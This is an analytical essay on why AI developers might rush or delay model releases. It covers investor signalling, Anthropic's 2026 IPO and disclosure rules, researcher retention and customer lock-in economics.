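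Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by describing how dangerous they are. The accusation grew louder in June. Anthropic confidentially filed for a public listing on June 1, and three days later it published a blog post saying that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development.

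In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that the blog post was a genuine call to slow down, and the computer scientist Mark Riedl describes the big AI companies as jumping on a "hype train" about self-improving AI. Both were responding to the post, but the article connects it with Mythos as part of a pattern that makes some researchers wary. Another critic, in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, declines to claim that Anthropic times its warnings to raise its valuation, because it can't be proved.

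In Spence's signalling model, refusing to sell an AI model is a poor signal of its quality, because a developer with a weak model gives up little by refusing. If Anthropic had only announced that Mythos was too dangerous to release, investors would have had good reason to be sceptical. Giving outsiders access was much more informative, since they could check whether the model found real flaws in their own software. Anthropic then released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, twelve days after the May round, which it could not have done if it had been bluffing about Mythos's capabilities.

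This evidence suggests that the capability was real but does little to establish the motive. Anthropic could have been both worried about hackers and pleased with the publicity. It also had a practical reason to wait. Nolan reports that the company was struggling to serve existing customers at peak hours, so it may have lacked the chips to sell a large new model widely.

In judging release pressure, the order of events matters more than the motive. Anthropic raised $65 billion while Mythos, its best model, was still unavailable to the public. It was selling other models and had promised a wider release soon, but it did not need to release Mythos before raising the money.

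### Companies funded before they had a product

Two younger companies raised money with nothing on sale. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and said that it would not sell anything until it had built a safe superintelligent AI. It raised $1 billion that September, at a valuation that press reports put at $5 billion. By April 2025, still without a release or a public demonstration, it had raised about $2 billion more at a reported valuation of $32 billion, over six times the earlier figure.

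Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. The company raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation that July and released its first product, Tinker, in October. Tinker helps customers adapt existing open-weight models, so its release did not demonstrate a powerful new model.

Investors do not always need a product, then, but these founders had already given credible evidence of their ability by helping to lead the company that made ChatGPT. A weaker researcher could hardly have done the same. Few people have such a record, and it becomes less informative as years pass without new results.

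The sums were also comparatively small. Safe Superintelligence's roughly $3 billion would pay for only about three of the largest training runs of 2025, at close to $1 billion each. Anthropic raised more than twenty times as much in a single round in 2026. A company can raise enough on reputation to fund several years of research, but none has yet raised tens of billions of dollars on reputation alone.

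### What a public listing changes

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 per share, a price that was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). OpenAI plans to go public in 2027 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

Some analysts thought going public first could be decisive because investors might not have the appetite for offerings as large as Anthropic's and OpenAI's at once, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* gives the opposite view, that the order mattered little because Wall Street already knew both companies well. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. If he is right, Anthropic's listing did not use up the available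 money, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

#### Disclosure rules

US law limits what a company may say to attract investors before a listing. Anthropic announced its confidential filing in June under a rule that permits only a brief notice, and it did not give a price or number of shares. Companies may still make their ordinary announcements to customers, so a product launch is one of the easier ways to stay in the news during this period.

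After the listing, the rules also restrict private demonstrations. A private company can show an unreleased model to a few investors and ask them to keep it confidential. Under the regulator's fair disclosure rule, a listed company generally cannot give important information to selected investors unless those investors agree to keep it confidential or the company also tells the public. Investors who agree usually cannot trade until the information is public. Listed developers therefore have more reason to demonstrate models publicly, though they can often keep a model secret from everyone.

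A listed company must also describe its risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of them in a filing of roughly 300. They include models acting outside the company's control and a catastrophe too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. After this disclosure, Anthropic would find it harder to call a serious accident unforeseeable, so it has some extra reason to test carefully. Mowshowitz thinks the filing still plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, so that Anthropic sounds more like a normal business.

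#### Quarterly results

Listed companies report their results every three months, which makes a short delay in releasing a model more visible. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026. If a model that brought in $0.57 billion a month had gone on sale one month later that quarter, revenue would have grown by 42%. The company would soon have recovered the sales, but investors would have seen a sharper slowdown in growth.

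Investors might react strongly to delayed sales. When Anthropic's third-quarter revenue figure became known in October, prediction markets lowered their estimate of the company's value by about 4%. Mowshowitz thinks the fall would have been larger if people had not already known that its models were doing badly against competitors. At a value of $1.5 trillion, 4% is $60 billion, about a hundred times the delayed sales. Anthropic does not lose that amount in cash, but the lower valuation matters when it next sells shares, uses them to buy another company or pays its staff with them.

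High expectations make disappointment more likely. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) puts Anthropic's valuation at about 40 times the past year's sales and quotes a PitchBook analyst who thinks the price already reflects most of the growth plan. If so, meeting the plan would do little to raise the share price, but missing it could cause a sharp fall.

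Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that investors should test whether the people with authority to pause a release would keep that authority if the company missed a revenue target. Anthropic's founders control just over half of the ordinary votes, so outside shareholders cannot simply overrule them. But the founders also own shares, so they would lose money if the price fell.

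#### A daily share price

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at just over $97. Five days later they fell below $83 (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, 2026). On December 3 they traded at $122.14, which valued the company at nearly $2.2 trillion (ABC Bourse, *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%*, 2026).

Swings this large make it hard to tell what investors think of any one decision. On November 30 the chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal oversight that would include limits on how quickly companies can develop the most advanced models (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO's Federal AI Proposal*, 2026). The shares finished the day 15.86% higher. Investors evidently did not panic at the idea of slower development, but the proposal probably did not cause the rise. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic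 to its main global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the proposal.

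## Public releases as a way to recruit and keep researchers

Developers compete for researchers as well as for investors. Few people have experience training the most advanced models, and those who leave take their know-how with them. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews evidence of "learning by hiring", in which a company gains technical knowledge by recruiting engineers from a better-informed one. When a researcher leaves for a competitor, the developer loses that person's work, and the competitor can also gain some of the developer's technical knowledge.

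The argument that secrecy drives researchers away has three premises:

1. Researchers value public credit for their work.
2. Papers and releases give them that credit.
3. Rivals can hire researchers who do not get it.

If all of these hold, a developer that keeps its work secret will lose staff or have to pay them more.

### What scientists give up in order to publish

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), by the economist Scott Stern, tests whether scientists accept lower salaries from employers that let them publish. Comparing salaries across companies can give the wrong answer, because companies that allow publication may also hire better scientists.

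Suppose a strong scientist can earn $90,000 in a job that allows publication or $120,000 in one that does not, while a weaker scientist can earn $60,000 with publication or $80,000 without it. Either would earn 25% less in the job that allows publication. But if the strong scientist takes the job with publication and the weaker one takes the job without it, they earn $90,000 and $80,000, and publication appears to raise pay.

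Stern avoided this problem by studying postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers and comparing the offers to the same person. In simplified form,

log W = A − dP + e

W is the salary in one offer to a scientist, and A is how highly employers in general value that scientist. P is 1 if the job allows publication and 0 if not, and e covers other differences between jobs. Subtracting one of a scientist's offers from another removes A, so Stern could estimate the discount d. He found that jobs allowing publication paid roughly a quarter less. The discount remained when he left out academic jobs, but it appeared only when he compared offers to the same person.

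Scientists differ widely in how much they care about publishing. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) used data on more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about to look for work. Over a third of those most likely to seek industrial research jobs would give up publishing without extra pay, while almost no amount of money would persuade some candidates to do so. Candidates who considered themselves highly able or had trained at top institutions wanted more money to give it up. AI developers compete hardest for people like these, so they may have to pay more than an average employer to hire researchers who can't publish.

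In *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, those who valued papers mainly as a way to get a better job needed less extra pay to give up publishing than those who wanted to advance knowledge. An AI developer can compensate the first group fairly easily.

### Pay in company shares

Stern's percentage is a poor guide to how much pay the best-paid AI researchers would give up to publish. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis put Meta's typical offer to researchers it was trying to poach at $200 million over four years. A quarter of that is $12.5 million a year, and few people would value publishing that highly.

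Shares also give researchers a reason to want secrecy. Someone with $20 million of company shares loses $200,000 if a published method helps competitors enough to lower the company's value by 1%. A salaried biologist has much less to lose. But a researcher who owns shares also gains if a successful launch raises their value at the next funding round, and so may want an early release even without caring about credit.

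Employees usually receive their shares over several years and forfeit any they haven't yet received if they leave. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that OpenAI has shortened this period for new employees' stock options and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. The shorter period makes OpenAI more attractive to new employees, but it also makes leaving easier because they can keep their options sooner.

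### Papers, open weights and products

A paper names its authors and explains what they did, so other researchers can judge them as individuals. Open weights let outsiders test and build on a model, which shows how good the team is but not who did what. A product reaches many more people, but most of the credit goes to the company and a few leaders.

*Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) reports that companies let researchers publish papers partly to recruit others, and that people often took Apple's lack of papers as a sign that its research was not very advanced.

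Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has since become more secretive. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers. Carlini (2025), a well-known researcher, explains in *Career Update* that he quit DeepMind after seven years because getting his security papers approved had become much harder. He joined Anthropic, which he says publishes safety research but not its work on training better models.

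DeepMind could have addressed Carlini's complaint without releasing any model sooner. Competition over products may reduce publishing, since DeepMind restricted papers to stop competitors from benefiting. Some of its researchers also disliked the new emphasis on products. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 expected a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

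In 2025 Apple's model team wanted to release several models as open source, but the company's software chief, Craig Federighi, opposed it, according to The Information's *Why Apple Is Losing Ground in the AI Talent War*. The head of the team, Ruoming Pang, left for Meta that July. About a dozen AI staff left Apple for rivals in the first seven months of the year, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Real AI Crisis Isn't Siri* (2025).

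Pay could explain these departures just as well. Pang's package was worth $200 million, and Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was offering significantly more than Apple paid for similar work. The release might also have damaged the team's reputation, because it would have shown how much worse the models became when Apple shrank them to fit on iPhones.

Noam Shazeer's first departure from Google is a clearer case of a company losing a researcher by withholding a product. He left in 2021 because Google would not release a chatbot he had developed with a colleague, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), a Chinese article on Google's loss of two famous researchers. Haranas (2026) notes in *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru* that Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to get back Shazeer, key members of his team and their technology. He then helped lead Gemini, which Google does release,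 but still left for OpenAI in June 2026.

### Which companies kept their researchers

If public credit were the main thing keeping researchers at a company, the most open developers should have the best retention. Two firms, SignalFire and Zeki, have published relevant figures. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, tracks careers across the technology industry. Its retention rate is the share of employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. OODA Loop reports SignalFire's later figures for engineers hired per departure. Zeki, the data company behind Nolan's article, counts only researchers and advanced engineers.

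| Company | Retention after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure, 2025 (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 (2025) |

Anthropic leads on every measure even though it keeps its model weights private. Meta released the weights of its Llama models and had the lowest retention. This counts against openness as a major influence on where researchers choose to work, but the comparison covers only four companies, and Meta's staff may have left because later Llama models disappointed.

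Hires per departure partly measures growth. A company that is expanding quickly can have a high ratio even if many people leave. The share of staff who leave in a year is roughly

annual growth ÷ (hires per departure − 1)

Zeki puts annual growth in research and engineering staff at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. The formula gives departures of about 7% of the starting staff at Anthropic (1.52 ÷ 21) and 21% at OpenAI (0.97 ÷ 4.7). These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022, but they suggest that faster growth does not fully explain Anthropic's lead.

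DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder links the decline to the tighter publication rules. The timing fits, but DeepMind was also turning towards products, and its competitors were offering more money. Of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. People who mainly wanted to publish new ways of making models more capable would be unlikely to choose Anthropic first.

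Public credit can also make researchers harder to keep. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 researchers credited on the paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, have left the company. One of them, John Jumper, had shared a Nobel Prize for the work. If publishing a paper made a job worth $100,000 a year more to a researcher but raised their best outside offer by $300,000 a year, the employer would have to pay another $200,000 a year to keep them.

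Noncompete clauses limit how quickly rivals can hire researchers. Some senior DeepMind staff must wait a year on full pay before joining a competitor, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). By then, much of what they know about DeepMind's next model is out of date.

### Money, computing power and mission

Meta's hiring campaign in mid-2025 showed that money can make up for a lack of prestige. Palazzolo and Huang, in *What Zuckerberg's New AI Team is Good At*, count two executives and 14 researchers among the early recruits, most of them from OpenAI. The OpenAI recruits already worked for the maker of ChatGPT, so they are very unlikely to have left because their employer was too obscure. Meta also hired Daniel Gross, the head of Safe Superintelligence, after failing to buy that company, according to Axios' *These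 AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025).

Money was not always enough to recruit or keep researchers. SemiAnalysis reports that some leaders at OpenAI turned down offers of a billion dollars. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that several of Meta's recruits left quickly. Another researcher, Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines in 2026 and had moved to Meta by August, according to Fried's *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026).

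Anthropic had strong retention even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers. Staff may have stayed for the mission, but those with shares also gained a lot financially, because the company's valuation rose about 24-fold between March 2025 and its public listing in November 2026. Axios reports that Amodei has worried about new staff coming for the money.

Departing researchers themselves cite the chance to get shares before a public listing. Five current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan four reasons for the exits: cash offers, shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, low morale, and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. That frustration could create pressure to release models, since a company that is visibly behind may need a strong launch to reassure its staff. For Anthropic, the attraction of pre-listing shares ended in November.

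Researchers also want enough chips to test their ideas. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called "the most compute per researcher" an advantage in attracting people, in an interview quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). A release can leave researchers with fewer chips, because serving customers uses them too. If 1,000 researchers share 100,000 chips and the company moves a fifth of the chips to serving customers, each researcher's share falls from 100 chips to 80. More sales may pay for new chips later.

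A rushed launch could also drive away researchers whose sense of mission leads them to favour delay. Some researchers have signed a statement asking for slower development, and *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a rebellion at their own companies.

### Access to models that outsiders cannot use

An unreleased model may attract researchers. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May 2026, six weeks after the company demonstrated Mythos Preview and before the public could use a model of that class. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he would help launch a team using Claude to speed up pretraining research. Karpathy called the next few years at the frontier "especially formative", according to Fortune (2026). This explains why he wanted to work at a leading developer,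 but not whether access to Mythos influenced his decision.

Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left the company in July 2026 and was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI. Carlini's most important reason for joining Anthropic was the chance to influence advanced models before they reached the public. People with these interests can do much of the work they care about before a model is released.

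Demonstrating a model without releasing it may recruit some researchers better than releasing it would. Outsiders will be drawn to a private model only if they believe it is good, and a demonstration can persuade them of that while access to the model remains a reason to join. The advantage is limited because, even after a release, employees can change the model and study its training in ways that customers cannot.

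### The effect of a single month

Delaying one launch by a month probably has little effect on staffing. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers and 12% leave each year, or ten a month. If the delay raises that month's departures by a tenth, the developer loses one extra person. Replacing that person at a cost of $10 million is less than 3% of the $390 million in sales that a month's delay cost Anthropic in the earlier example. The loss is large only if the person is one of the few a rival would pay $200 million to hire.

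Some researchers may even stay longer because a release is delayed. Andrew Tulloch, one of the industry's highest-paid researchers, put off leaving Meta until it launched its Muse models in September 2026, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). An outright refusal to release is more likely to drive researchers out, because it gives them nothing to wait for. Shazeer left Google after such a refusal.

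## First-mover advantage and customer lock-in

A late launch can also send customers to a competitor. The developer loses only their business in the meantime if they come back as soon as its new model is out, but far more if they stay away for years. This loss is the C in the comparison of costs and benefits, and it depends mainly on lock-in, which is how hard it is for customers to change supplier.

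### The evidence on being first

First-mover advantage is the benefit a company gets from entering a new market early. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, reviewed the research and identified three main sources. A pioneer can gain a lead in technology, take control of scarce assets, or win buyers who would then find it costly to switch. Later entrants have advantages too. They benefit from the pioneer's spending, know more about what customers want, and can use a new technology to enter the market while the pioneer is slow to adapt.

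UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip* describes several later studies that cast doubt on whether being first is usually an advantage. In 1993 Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis found that nearly half of market pioneers had failed, and that researchers had often mistaken a successful follower for the pioneer. A 2003 study found that pioneers were on average less profitable in the long run.

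A pioneer's success may owe little to its timing. In an encyclopedia entry, *First Mover Advantage*, Lieberman (2010) warns that a pioneer may do well because of the skills that allowed it to be first. An AI developer with the best researchers will tend to launch early and sell a lot, but its sales do not show that launching a month earlier would have helped.

A company can be first with a fundamentally new product or with a new generation of an existing one, a distinction Lieberman and Montgomery (2012) draw in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*. For most people, ChatGPT was a new kind of product in 2022, whereas most model launches since then have been new generations. Early leads often disappear when the generation changes. The European phone companies that pioneered 2G lost their advantages in market share and profit when 3G arrived, according to a 2016 study described in UCLA Anderson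 Review. AI developers replace their models every few months, so an advantage that depends on one generation will not last long.

Being first to market is different from having the best model at the moment. When a competitor launches a better model, customers who chose the earlier one for its quality will leave, and any who stay must have another reason.

### Why customers stay

Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains that switching costs arise when a customer has made an investment in one seller and would have to repeat it with another. Someone who changes software has to learn the new program, for instance. Four other things can help a company keep its customers:

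- Network effects make a product more useful as more people use it. They can be direct, as with telephones, or indirect, as when a popular computer attracts more software.
- Learning from user data lets a developer improve its next model by studying how people use the current one.
- Habit keeps customers who could easily move but do not think about it.
- Brand attracts customers before they have compared the products.

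Direct network effects are weak for chatbots, since a chatbot answers one person just as well if nobody else uses it. User data helps a developer only by improving its model, so it gives no protection once a competitor has a better one. Switching costs and habit can keep customers even then.

A business that weighs up a move should switch if

b × L > S

A customer gains from switching to a better model only if the extra monthly benefit, multiplied by the number of months before the present supplier catches up, exceeds the cost of switching. If switching costs $300,000 and the better model is worth an extra $50,000 a month, its lead has to last more than six months.

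The investor Tunguz (2026) writes in *The AI Colander* that startups build on whichever model is best this month and switch the next, and that customers gain bargaining power every 41 days. If a lead lasted only 41 days, the business in the example would gain about $67,000 by switching, less than the cost of the move, so it should stay with its current model. A startup that can change models for $1,000 should switch every time a new model takes the lead. Rapid progress can therefore make customers with high switching costs more loyal, because no lead lasts long enough to justify the move.

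Lock-in does not always favour the company that arrived first. Klemperer notes that companies with many locked-in customers tend to charge higher prices, which makes it easier for a new company to win customers who have not yet chosen. *Entry Deterrence in Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) shows that a company able to enter early can earn less over time than an identical one that has to wait.

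### Learning from user data

*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) studies companies that publish open models, using data from the model-hosting website Hugging Face. It estimates that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs. The paper explains the gap by what companies learn from the people who adapt their models. This knowledge improves the next model, which then attracts more users.

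Jamison and Yu infer the value of this learning from the companies' choices. They assume that companies open their models because doing so is profitable, so later benefits must make up for any shortfall in the immediate ones. Their calculation would give much the same result for a company that opened its models to hurt competitors or to attract researchers.

Launching a closed model a month earlier gives its developer an extra month of usage data. This data is most useful to a developer with few users, or one whose model people use in a new way. A developer with 100 million users will probably see the common problems within days, so the rest of the month adds less. Storing data can also deter customers, as Fable's data retention problems may have done.

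### Consumers

ChatGPT is the strongest candidate for a first-mover advantage among consumers. Similarweb, a company that estimates website and app traffic, found that people who used ChatGPT's website in August 2026 visited it an average of 11.9 times that month, compared with 8.6 times for Claude's. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Similarweb attributes the difference to how long people have used each product. Most ChatGPT users started in 2022 or 2023, and most Claude users started in 2026. Long use may build a habit, but the people who like a product most are also the most likely to keep using it for years.

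ChatGPT has been losing market share while its traffic grows. Visits to generative AI websites rose by 70% to an average of 9.5 billion a month between June 2025 and May 2026, according to *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026). ChatGPT's share fell as Meta AI, Claude, Grok and Perplexity grew quickly. But its US traffic rose by 48% over a year, according to *The big winners and losers in U.S. website traffic* (Jarboe, 2026). If its traffic grew at the same rate worldwide, its share would have fallen by about an eighth, for example from 80% to 70%.

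Claude's growth shows how quickly consumers will try a competitor. Its website had 203 million visits in January 2026, 824 million in April and 950 million in August. The August figure was about a tenth of the earlier monthly average for all generative AI sites. Similarweb warns against treating its traffic shares as market shares, partly because they exclude most sales to businesses.

Many of these people may have kept using ChatGPT too. Using several competing suppliers at once, called multi-homing, is easy when the basic versions are free. *AI Search Isn't Replacing Google, It's Layering On Top* (Jarboe, 2026) describes a similar pattern in which people use AI assistants alongside Google search rather than in place of it. The share of new Claude users who were still visiting after six months rose from 25% to 45%, but that figure includes people who use both Claude and ChatGPT.

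Consumers do not seem to respond much to each new model. Visits to Claude's website have stayed between 947 million and 969 million a month since May, even though Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June. Visits were highest in July, after access to Fable 5 returned, but only 2% above the lowest month. These figures may understate the effect, because use of Claude's mobile apps kept growing and people on free plans may not have had the new model.

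#### Default placement and memory

Google can reach people who never choose a chatbot by building Gemini into Google Search and its office software. Similarweb's figures for the Gemini website exclude this use, and its figures for Grok exclude use inside the social network X. They therefore understate use of assistants from the companies that benefit most from default placement. Such a company has less need to launch early, since many people will use its assistant without comparing it with others.

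Stored memory and chat history are closer to a true switching cost. An assistant with information about a user's job and writing style can give better answers, and a new assistant starts without that information. The disadvantage of switching grows with use, which favours whichever assistant a person tried first. Users can reduce it by copying their saved details to the new assistant, and someone who mostly asks unrelated questions loses little by switching.

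#### How reliable the usage figures are

Totals vary widely with the counting method. *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026) describes a study with a total about eight times Similarweb's. In September, ChatGPT sent more visitors than any other chatbot to 91% of the 1,000 most popular websites, according to *Which of the top 1,000 websites get the most visits from AI* (locaihost_data, 2026). This supports the view that ChatGPT is still well ahead, but the measure favors chatbots that show more links.

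Similarweb also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells traffic data and says Anthropic and its competitors may be among its customers, though it owns no Anthropic shares.

### Businesses

Businesses usually have more to redo when they change models. They have to connect the new model to their own systems, adapt their instructions to it and test the results. Their security staff also need to approve how the supplier handles confidential data.

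In *Anthropic*, a June assessment for PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) argues that switching costs outlast a lead in quality. Rolfes estimates that leads on benchmark tests have a half-life of six to 12 months. Claude Code had 54% of the market for coding tools in large companies, and Rolfes thinks customers had built it too deeply into their software systems and compliance procedures to replace it easily.

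Rolfes was more cautious in a later Morningstar interview, *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, which lists deep integration among the hurdles Anthropic still faces. Rolfes says that customers go back and forth between Anthropic and OpenAI, and that Anthropic needs them to settle on one. PitchBook, a Morningstar company that sells data and research to investors, has not published a direct measure of how many customers leave.

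Anthropic's net revenue retention does not show whether its customers are locked in. Rolfes estimated it at 140%, with an upper limit of 170%, but the company later reported a figure of about 900%. If 50 of 100 customers left and the other 50 spent 18 times as much as before, net revenue retention would still be 900%. Some of those who stayed might also be spending even more with OpenAI.

#### Contracts and gateways

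Minimum-spend contracts lock customers in. A customer that has promised Anthropic $10 million a year can still try a competitor, but it would owe Anthropic the money anyway, so the competitor's model would have to be worth its full price on top of that. Most of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, so these contracts probably explain little of its growth so far.

Gateways such as OpenRouter reduce lock-in by giving customers access to many companies' models through one connection, so customers can change models with a small edit to their settings. Cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock also offer models from several developers, and a business that has already approved Amazon may have fewer security checks to repeat when it switches. With either, customers still need to test whether a new model does the job as well as the old one.

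### Users who stay with the first model that works

The most detailed public evidence on retention comes from OpenRouter. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) grouped each model's users by the month they started and measured what share came back in later months. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still using that model in the fifth month. Later groups were much less likely to stay.

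Aubakirova and colleagues compare some early users of a model to Cinderella, whose foot was the only one to fit the glass slipper. These users have a task that no existing model can do, so they try each new one. When one works, they build their systems around it and stop looking. People who adopt the model later tend to have tasks that several models can do, and they switch more readily. With GPT-4o mini, only the group that started at its launch in July 2024 stayed. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never had a group that stayed.

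If this is right, the first model to solve a particular problem gains the advantage, even if its developer entered the market late. The model has to be the best at that task when it comes out, but users then stay with it after something better appears.

The data do not prove this explanation. Aubakirova and colleagues identified the loyal groups by their retention and did not check whether those users had an unsolved problem beforehand. People who try a model in its first month may simply be more serious users. They also measured retention by model, so someone who moved from Claude 4 Sonnet to a newer Claude model would count as a loss even though Anthropic kept the customer.

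Retention could be higher outside the study's sample, which covers one platform and leaves out most use by large companies. People who choose a gateway are also probably unusually willing to switch.

Both organisations behind the study have a stake in its conclusions. OpenRouter sells access to many models, so it benefits if customers believe they need more than one. The venture capital firm a16z invests in startups, which look more valuable if early users stay. In *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect*, a16z presents the finding as a new rule for judging AI products.

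Some of the study's other results suggest weaker lock-in. Anthropic received more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the period, but its share fell below 60% for the first time in November 2025. OpenAI's share had risen from about 2% to 8% since July. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and then came back, apparently after trying the alternatives. A developer that loses customers because of a late launch may therefore get some of them back.

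### Anthropic's third quarter of 2026

If customers switch easily, a developer should lose them soon after its models fall behind. Anthropic may have been in this position in the third quarter of 2026. Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, reported the first revenue figures, which Anthropic later revised up slightly.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Increase on previous quarter | Growth |
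|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – | – |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion | 144% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion | 47% |

Blodget (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* that Anthropic's revenue barely grew between July and September. Figures that Rolfes gave Morningstar support this. They imply revenue of about $5.4 billion in July, which leaves an average of $5.8 billion a month for August and September. That is growth of about 5% a month, compared with about 35% a month between the first and second quarters.

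As noted earlier, Mowshowitz blames the slowdown mainly on how Anthropic's models compared with competitors'. If that is right, many customers respond to model quality within a few months, and lock-in is weak.

Growth may have slowed for several other reasons. Fast growth is harder to sustain at a larger size, and repeating the second quarter's 144% would have meant adding almost $17 billion in three months. Revenue was still 12 times what it had been a year earlier (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*). Discounts and price cuts played only a small part, since growth would have been about 52% without them. Use may dip in the summer, and a shortage of chips may have limited sales.

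Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue stopped rising, as one would expect if its models had lost their lead. But total revenue doesn't show whether existing customers cut back or new ones went elsewhere. Existing customers would cut back if lock-in were weak, while strong lock-in would mean that the losses came mostly from new customers.

To tell these apart, researchers would need data on monthly spending by customers who joined before July. Mowshowitz expects revenue growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, but that would not be enough evidence because it could result from better models or from the end of a summer dip.

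### One early launch or many

Lock-in affects both when a delay is costly and how much it costs. Suppose a market has 100,000 customers, each worth $1,000 a month in margin, and 10,000 new customers arrive this month. A developer launches a month late and loses 10% of the customers choosing a supplier that month. Those customers stay with a competitor until they next reconsider.

| | Strong lock-in: 5% reconsider each month | Weak lock-in: 50% reconsider each month |
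|---|---|---|
| Customers choosing this month | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| Customers lost through the delay | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Average time before they reconsider | 20 months | 2 months |
| Total margin lost | $30 million | $12 million |

In general, the loss is

f × m × (K + n/s)

where f is the share of choosing customers that the developer loses, m is the monthly margin on each, K is the number of existing customers in the market, n is the number of new ones, and s is the share of existing customers who reconsider each month. The figure for lock-in, s, affects only the part of the loss that comes from new customers. If there were none, the delay would cost $10 million in both cases, because customers who reconsider often are easier to lose but also return sooner.

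Strong lock-in creates the most urgency in a young market, when many customers are making their first choice. *Coordination and Lock-In*, by Farrell and Klemperer, describes this early contest as competition "for the market". A developer then has a strong reason to release one good model before its rivals do, even if that leaves less time for testing. Once most customers have chosen, the timing of a launch affects fewer of their decisions.

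When lock-in is weak, a developer can recover fairly quickly from one late launch, but it has to keep matching its competitors to retain its customers. This puts pressure on every launch, and a developer that responds by launching more often has less time to test each model.

Announcing a model before its release can relieve both kinds of pressure. Klemperer lists such announcements among the ways companies compete for customers before those customers are locked in. When Anthropic said in May that it expected to offer Mythos-class models within weeks, some businesses may have put off signing a long contract with a competitor. A customer whose current model works reasonably well can wait, but one with an urgent problem that only a competitor's model can solve has little reason to.

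## Launch timing when a rival may go first

A developer deciding when to launch a model has to guess when its competitors will launch theirs. If it fears losing customers and attention to a rival, it may launch earlier than it otherwise would, which economists call pre-emption. But later entrants have advantages too, so waiting is sometimes better. Economists study this choice with timing games, in which each company decides only when to act.

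### Leaders and followers

Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, analysed two firms deciding when to adopt an invention that lowers their production costs. The firm that adopts first takes profit from the other, but adoption gets cheaper with time. An AI developer faces a similar trade-off, because another month of work can make a model better or cheaper to run.

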